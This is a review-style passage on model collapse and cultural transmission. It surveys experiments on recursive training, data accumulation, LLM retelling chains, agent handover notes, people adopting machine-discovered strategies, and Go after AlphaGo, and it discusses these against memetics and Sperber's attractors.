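Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested this idea on two models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. For ten generations, they trained each model on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. They restarted from the original model each time, just as each child in a human transmission chain starts afresh, so that only the data would change.

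Guo and colleagues compared keeping all the passages, keeping a random 70%, and using a task-based filter to keep the 70% that a larger model scored highest. The larger model scored whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage was consistent, and whether its meaning survived a summary. Guo and colleagues treat these tasks as a substitute for the need to communicate.

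The compositionality score measured how closely similarity in meaning matched similarity in sentence structure. In LLaMA-2 without a filter, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

| LLaMA-2 | Start | No filter, generation 10 | Random filter, generation 10 | Task-based filter, generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
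| Regularity of English verbs | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Zipf exponent | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Discarding text did not help by itself, since the random filter discarded just as much. The score's rise and fall also fits the theory that simplification first makes a language more regular and then removes its distinctions. To check whether the early rise came merely from cleaning up messy text, Guo and colleagues started another chain from artificially regular passages. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, so this check is weaker than they suggest.

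The verbs give clearer evidence of a learner's bias. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, and some tenth-generation text contained "goed". Drift is a poor explanation for "goed", because ordinary writing contains almost no examples to copy. Separate runs would also tend to diverge under drift, but all five unfiltered runs ended with compositionality between 0.29 and 0.33. Part of this shared bias may come from the researchers' text-generation settings, which excluded the least likely words at each step and so would push every run away from rare forms.

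The experiment has other limits. Both models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, each condition had only five runs, and the researchers measured compositionality only in English. The judge also never replied to the writer, as a person in conversation would. Even with the judge's filter, the text differed from human language. It scored higher for compositionality than the human average of 0.43, and its irregular verb forms still declined by 15%.

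Guo and colleagues also misread a lower Zipf exponent as evidence of narrowing. The exponent describes how quickly word frequency falls from the most common word to rarer ones. At 1.07, the top word is about 12 times as common as the tenth, and at 0.82 only about 7 times, so a lower exponent means a flatter distribution. Their vocabulary count is better evidence of narrowing, since it fell from 28,412 words to 14,209.

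### Keeping the old data

Most of these chains replace all or nearly all of the old data in every generation, which real developers have no reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding each generation's output to the existing data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The error on unseen stories rose from generation to generation when each model's stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the old ones were kept.

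Accumulating data also enlarges the training set, so the researchers tried replacing the old stories with equally large sets of purely synthetic ones. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

A proof for simple linear models shows why. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit, like 1 + 1 + 1 + …. If data accumulate, generation *i* adds error proportional to 1/*i*², so the total stays bounded, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. If the dataset grows but is purely synthetic, the total follows 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

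These results concern average error, which can stay low while rare content disappears. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on accumulating pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly and the models apparently stopped drawing details such as glasses. TinyStories is also a poor test of whether rare human writing survives, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained only on real data.

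Developers may also be unable to train on all the accumulated data. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, compared three ways of using the available data. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, error seems to level off when each model trains on a sample of the accumulated data, but nobody has proved that it must. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that when training mixes real and synthetic data, the share of synthetic data has a safe upper limit that depends on the task. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) builds on Shumailov's experiment and finds that collapse is milder when models differ from one another.

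### One real data point

In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) proved that very little real data can prevent total collapse in some simple models. They studied exponential families, a class of probability models that includes bell curves and coin flips. The paper appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that a single human-made data point was enough, but the mathematical result assumes one new real data point in every round of training.

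One real data point can matter among millions of synthetic ones because drift also weakens as the sample grows. With M synthetic points, the real point pulls the model back by an amount proportional to 1/M, and drift adds variance proportional to 1/M in each round, so the balance between them doesn't depend on M. A prior can have the same protective effect, but not in every model. In one example, the chain collapsed to zero despite a prior, while real data prevented the collapse.

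A model that avoids total collapse can still be inaccurate. Suppose half of all real recipes rest the dough overnight, and each round includes one real recipe. Jangjoo and colleagues' formula implies that, in the long run, the model's share of overnight recipes is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. It takes about 50 real recipes per round to reduce the typical error to five percentage points. The result would be worse for saffron, because the one real recipe would contain it only about once in 1,000 rounds. Large neural networks also differ greatly from these simple models, and Roudi told Live Science that the next step was to test the result on larger models.

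### Whether collapse has happened

Whether an experiment shows model collapse depends on how collapse is defined. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any rise in average error, a rise without limit, the loss of rare content and the appearance of invented content. In one earlier experiment, the error of an image model doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. Schaeffer and Gerstgrasser have worked together on this subject, so their papers are not independent of each other.

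Live Science reports that collapse has not happened in any deployed system. Science News says in *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* that large AI companies have ways of preventing it. Schaeffer and colleagues expect average performance to hold up as developers add data and filter it better. They also expect models to lose some rare content, but cannot say how much. Early collapse would be hard to notice in a deployed model because standard tests mostly measure performance on common material.

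### Collapse and memes

The saffron example fits memetics because each recipe is a separate unit that models copy whole. But bell curves, which have no such units, also collapse. Copying units also doesn't explain "goed", which comes from applying the regular past-tense pattern to an irregular verb.

Model collapse also challenges the importance Dawkins gave to copying fidelity. In the Wright–Fisher model every copy is perfect, yet nearly all variants eventually disappear, because chance determines how many copies each one leaves. Where chance dominates, more real data or larger samples would help more than better copying.

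The learner's contribution is easier to see in the language experiments. Chance is the more likely cause when separate runs lose different items, but a bias shared by the learners is more likely when all the runs move towards regular verbs. Regular verbs behave like Sperber's attractors because learners arrive at them even from text that contains few of those exact forms.

A filter acts as selection only if it favours some variants over others. Guo and colleagues' random filter just made the sample smaller, which if anything strengthens drift, while their task-based filter gave useful passages more descendants. The developers who choose the tasks therefore decide what survives, and a clearly written recipe could survive even if it made bad bread. Beam search favours whatever is already probable, so a stock phrase can become more common because it is already common. Such a phrase is the closest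 thing in these experiments to Dawkins's trait that spreads because it is "advantageous to itself".

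## Experiments and field data on people and models learning from each other

Models also pass text to one another without retraining when one summarises, rewrites or extends what another has written. In experiments on such chains, the model stays the same and only the text changes, so any steady trend comes from the model's tendencies and its instructions. Researchers can also put people in some positions in the chain to see what they learn from a machine and what they keep.

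### Stories retold by a chatbot

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) repeated five experiments that other researchers had run with people. They gave a story to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, asked it for a shorter version, and then asked it to shorten its own summary. Each experiment had five chains, most with three steps.

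When ChatGPT summarised stories, it tended to keep the same kinds of content as people do. It kept a warning that a running shoe's strap could sprain an ankle far more often than a remark that the fabric might smell, and a student's affair with a professor more often than the same student's oversleeping. One story left it unclear whether a man was helping an old woman with her bag or stealing it, and the summaries mostly gave ambiguous details like this a negative interpretation. The estimated gap between the shares of favoured and other details kept ranged from about 6 percentage points for details that fitted gender stereotypes to about 52 for threats.

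Evolution is the usual explanation for such preferences in people, since ignoring a danger does more harm than ignoring good news. A language model has no such history, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that it inherits the preferences from its training text, which people had already filtered by retelling some stories and forgetting others. Two differences from the human results support the idea that the mechanism differs. Early in the chain, people had favoured details that broke with stereotypes, whereas ChatGPT favoured details that fit them from the first step. ChatGPT also retained gossip better than other social information, while people had retained both equally well.

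Most of the change came in the first summary, so asking the program to shorten a text once, as people ordinarily do, is enough to produce the bias.

### Where longer chains settle

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps and found changes they would have missed by looking at only one step. They told six models to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They used 20 starting texts and ran five chains for each combination of model, task and text, for a total of 1,800 chains. Software scored the texts for toxicity (rude or harmful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

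To see whether different texts approached the same end point, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line to each set of chains:

final value = a + s × starting value

A chain preserves the differences between texts if s is 1 and erases them if s is 0. The strength of the attractor is 1 − s, and its position is a / (1 − s), the value that a chain leaves unchanged. For example, if a recipe's length after one chain is 60 + 0.4 × its starting length, a 300-word recipe shrinks to 180 words after one chain and 132 after a second, while a 100-word recipe stays at 100.

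Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell almost to zero. Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, with "continue" the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter and GPT-4o-mini made them longer, so the models shared no attractor for length. In one comparison, Mistral-7B appeared less toxic than Llama3-8B after one step, but Llama3-8B was much less toxic after nine. A developer who tested only single answers would therefore have chosen the model that was more toxic over a long chain.

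Perez and colleagues also compared two models with versions further trained to follow instructions. That training seemed to strengthen the pull away from toxic language and shift the end points for length and difficulty. Sperber's attractors come from what human minds find easy or memorable, whereas some of the attractors in these models come from a company's training decisions.

The straight line allows only one end point, so it cannot describe the results for the two Llama models, where positivity settled into two clusters. In Henrich and Boyd's first model, selection can act only when there are two clusters. The cases that fit the method worst may therefore be the most interesting for cultural evolution.

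Instructions can also hide how a model usually behaves. In an earlier telephone-game experiment, models were instructed to relay messages "as accurately as possible". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues that this wording may make transmission look more faithful than it is.

### What survives a hundred retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, in chains of 100 steps. At each step, the model received only the previous message and a request to share its important parts. They ran every chain 100 times.

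One set of chains began with a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, which contained 26 details that the researchers looked for. On average, about nine details survived, in a text of about 50 words, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain. Hedges, quotations and percentages had half-lives of one to three steps.

A text could lose hedges without sounding more certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to wildly overconfident. All ten ended up sounding moderately confident. The gap between the most and least assertive versions shrank from 4.8 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale.

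One of these chain experiments included competition between arguments, which most leave out. A text on allowing apartment buildings in residential neighbourhoods gave four arguments, two that the researchers expected people to find strong and two weak. The environmental argument, one of the weak ones, kept 34% of its key terms when it was passed on alone but only 14% when it was passed on with the others. In a similar text about a controversial speaker at a university, the free speech argument kept more of its key terms with the others (27%) than alone (18%). This competition resembles Dawkins's picture of memes competing for limited attention, with the length of a summary as the limit. Over all eight arguments, competition reduced the share of key terms kept by 15 percentage points for the weak arguments and three for the strong ones, but with so few arguments the difference could be due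 to chance.

The intended reader also mattered. After 100 steps, 96% of the anxious posts about a new job still read as anxious. When the researchers then asked the model to pass the message to a human reader, the figure fell to 27%, and more than half of the posts became hopeful. These results can't show whether newer models have lost the preference for bad news found in the 2023 experiments, because the texts, instructions and measurements all differed.

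*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied chains of agents in which each agent leaves notes for its successor. All six models lost knowledge at each handover, and a chain of eight agents got only as far as a single agent did in about four lives. Most of the loss arose because each agent wrote its note from the previous note. When the writer could read the full record, a note of the same kind recovered most of what the chain had lost.

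*Machine culture* conjectured that models would reduce drift because they store culture as a book does. These results support this conjecture only where the record itself remains available. They don't show that models lose more information than people would, since neither experiment tested people in the same chain.

### People who learn from a machine

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) studied whether people would take up solutions from an algorithm. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people imitated a better but unintuitive solution, though later learners did not adopt it. Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that human bias may keep such solutions from lasting.

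In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) describe a follow-up with 1,155 people, which they used to look for conditions under which a solution would last. Players made ten moves through a network whose links carried gains or losses. A player who avoided every loss could earn at most 2,000 points, from ten gains of 200, but accepting three losses of 50 at the start gave access to links worth 400, and seven of those brought the total to 2,650.

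The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three players in the first generation were machines that had learned the game by reinforcement learning. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation, chose one and watched that player solve four networks. The players knew that some of the others might be machines, but not which ones.

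In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 found the better strategy. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose to learn from a machine, and the strategy lasted to the final generation in nine of the 15 populations. Every network was new, so learners had to understand the strategy and not just repeat the moves. About 40% of learners in the mixed populations described the strategy in writing afterwards, compared with 2% in the all-human populations. But the mixed populations' average lead shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last.

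Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's strategy to have a lasting influence on people. People must be unlikely to find the strategy themselves, able to learn it, and able to see that it works better. In pilot studies, people found simple strategies without help and failed to learn very long ones. In a computer simulation, machines made a lasting difference only if learners chose to learn from the best performer rather than from someone at random.

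The final task was designed to meet all three conditions. The result in nine of the 15 populations therefore shows that a machine's discovery can enter human culture and stay there, but not how often this happens. The last condition is hard to meet outside the laboratory, where few ideas are scored.

Models can also sometimes learn what they could not invent. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of agents developed new languages for a shared task. Llama-3.3-70B showed no ability to move away from English on its own, but it could partly learn and pass on languages that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had developed. It did better when it saw more of the earlier conversation, though its average performance stayed low.

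### Stories written in turns

The machine's contribution seems to differ in short-story writing, where there is no best strategy. Li and colleagues had people and GPT-4 Turbo write stories in six steps (a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision). In total, 333 people helped produce 427 versions of stories, and 227 others rated the versions for creativity on a seven-point scale. The researchers measured diversity by how much a story differed in meaning from others that began with the same prompt.

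Stories from all-AI chains scored higher for creativity than stories from all-human chains (5.10 vs. 4.35), but lower for diversity (0.19 vs. 0.53). Two AI chains with the same prompt both produced stories with a researcher who treats a conscious machine as compensation for the loss of his daughter. People who revised a story often cut or changed parts of the plot, while the AI mostly paraphrased.

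Putting a person into one role of an AI chain brought back some of the variety. The effect depended heavily on the role:

| What people did | Diversity of the final story |
|---|---|
| Revised | 0.40 |
| Planned | 0.36 |
| Wrote the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewed | 0.21 |

People's drafts started about as varied as the drafts the AI wrote from human plans, but lost more variety in the later AI revisions. An unusual premise may survive because every later step builds on it. Human revisers had the advantage of making the last changes. Their stories had the lowest average creativity score of the four groups, at 4.54, but the differences among the groups were not statistically significant.

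The story experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether several different models would produce more varied stories. The story and game results together show how machines could both add and reduce variation, a possibility *Machine culture* had allowed for. The game players gained a strategy that almost none of them would have found themselves, while the AI writers kept returning to similar plots.

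### Go after AlphaGo

These experiments restrict whom people can learn from and for how long, while professional Go players make their own choices throughout their careers, and their games are recorded. In May 2017 the Chinese professional Ke Jie began a match against AlphaGo with an early "3-3 point" move. According to The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017), players usually saved this risky move for the middle of the game, and only AlphaGo was known to open with it. A month earlier, in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, written for AlphaGo's developer DeepMind, Baker and Fan (2017) reported that players of all levels were trying new moves.

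Shin and colleagues (2023) provide more systematic evidence in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, which Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) cite as a sign that people now play Go significantly better because of AlphaGo's innovations. Brinkmann and colleagues also mention chess grandmasters who applied concepts from an AI system after seeing only a few examples.

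Slow changes in the game cannot easily explain an abrupt improvement. But strong programs also gave players an opponent that was always available and a way to check their own ideas, so players may have improved by copying the programs, by practising against them, or both. Only copying passes a cultural trait from machine to person.

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined more than four centuries of professional games. Brinkmann and colleagues say that recent shifts in opening moves are subtler and less "alien" in that historical context. *Four Centuries of Go*, a summary of the work in the newsletter The Fight to Spread Life, reports that openings were most varied in Japan's imperial era and became less so as the game spread around the world. If so, a researcher whose data began only a few years before AlphaGo could mistake part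 of an old trend for the program's influence.

It is similarly hard to tell whether people are learning words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve". If "delve" becomes more common in articles, writers may have picked it up, or a chatbot may have written the sentences. A rise in unscripted speech would be better evidence that people had learned the word, but researchers would still have to compare "delve" with words that were already spreading before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

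### Traits that cost their carriers

Memetics allows a trait to spread even when it harms its carriers, but none of these studies clearly shows this happening. Chains made only of models can't show it, because a prompted model isn't harmed by passing on one text rather than another. Testing it requires studying people who keep and spread something that harms them.

Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments with human readers provide part of such a case. In each experiment, about 200 people read either an original text or one that had been through the 100-step chain. They found the processed texts more credible and polished, but remembered the facts less well. A style that people trust more but learn less from would be a good candidate for a selfish trait. But these readers did not choose what to pass on, so the experiments show that they liked the style, but not that this would make it spread.

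In the reward game, players in six of the 15 mixed populations learned the machines' strategy, but later generations went back to avoiding losses, which earned less. Avoiding losses could lower a player's score by hundreds of points on a single network. One participant wrote that "picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all".

However, most people avoid losses on their own, so the strategy would return in every generation even if nobody copied it. That makes it an attractor in Sperber's sense. The case for memetics would be stronger if a losing strategy that people almost never invent spread because it was easy to copy. To test this with the same game, researchers could give the machines in the first generation a memorable but losing strategy, hide the scores, and see whether people were still using it four generations later.
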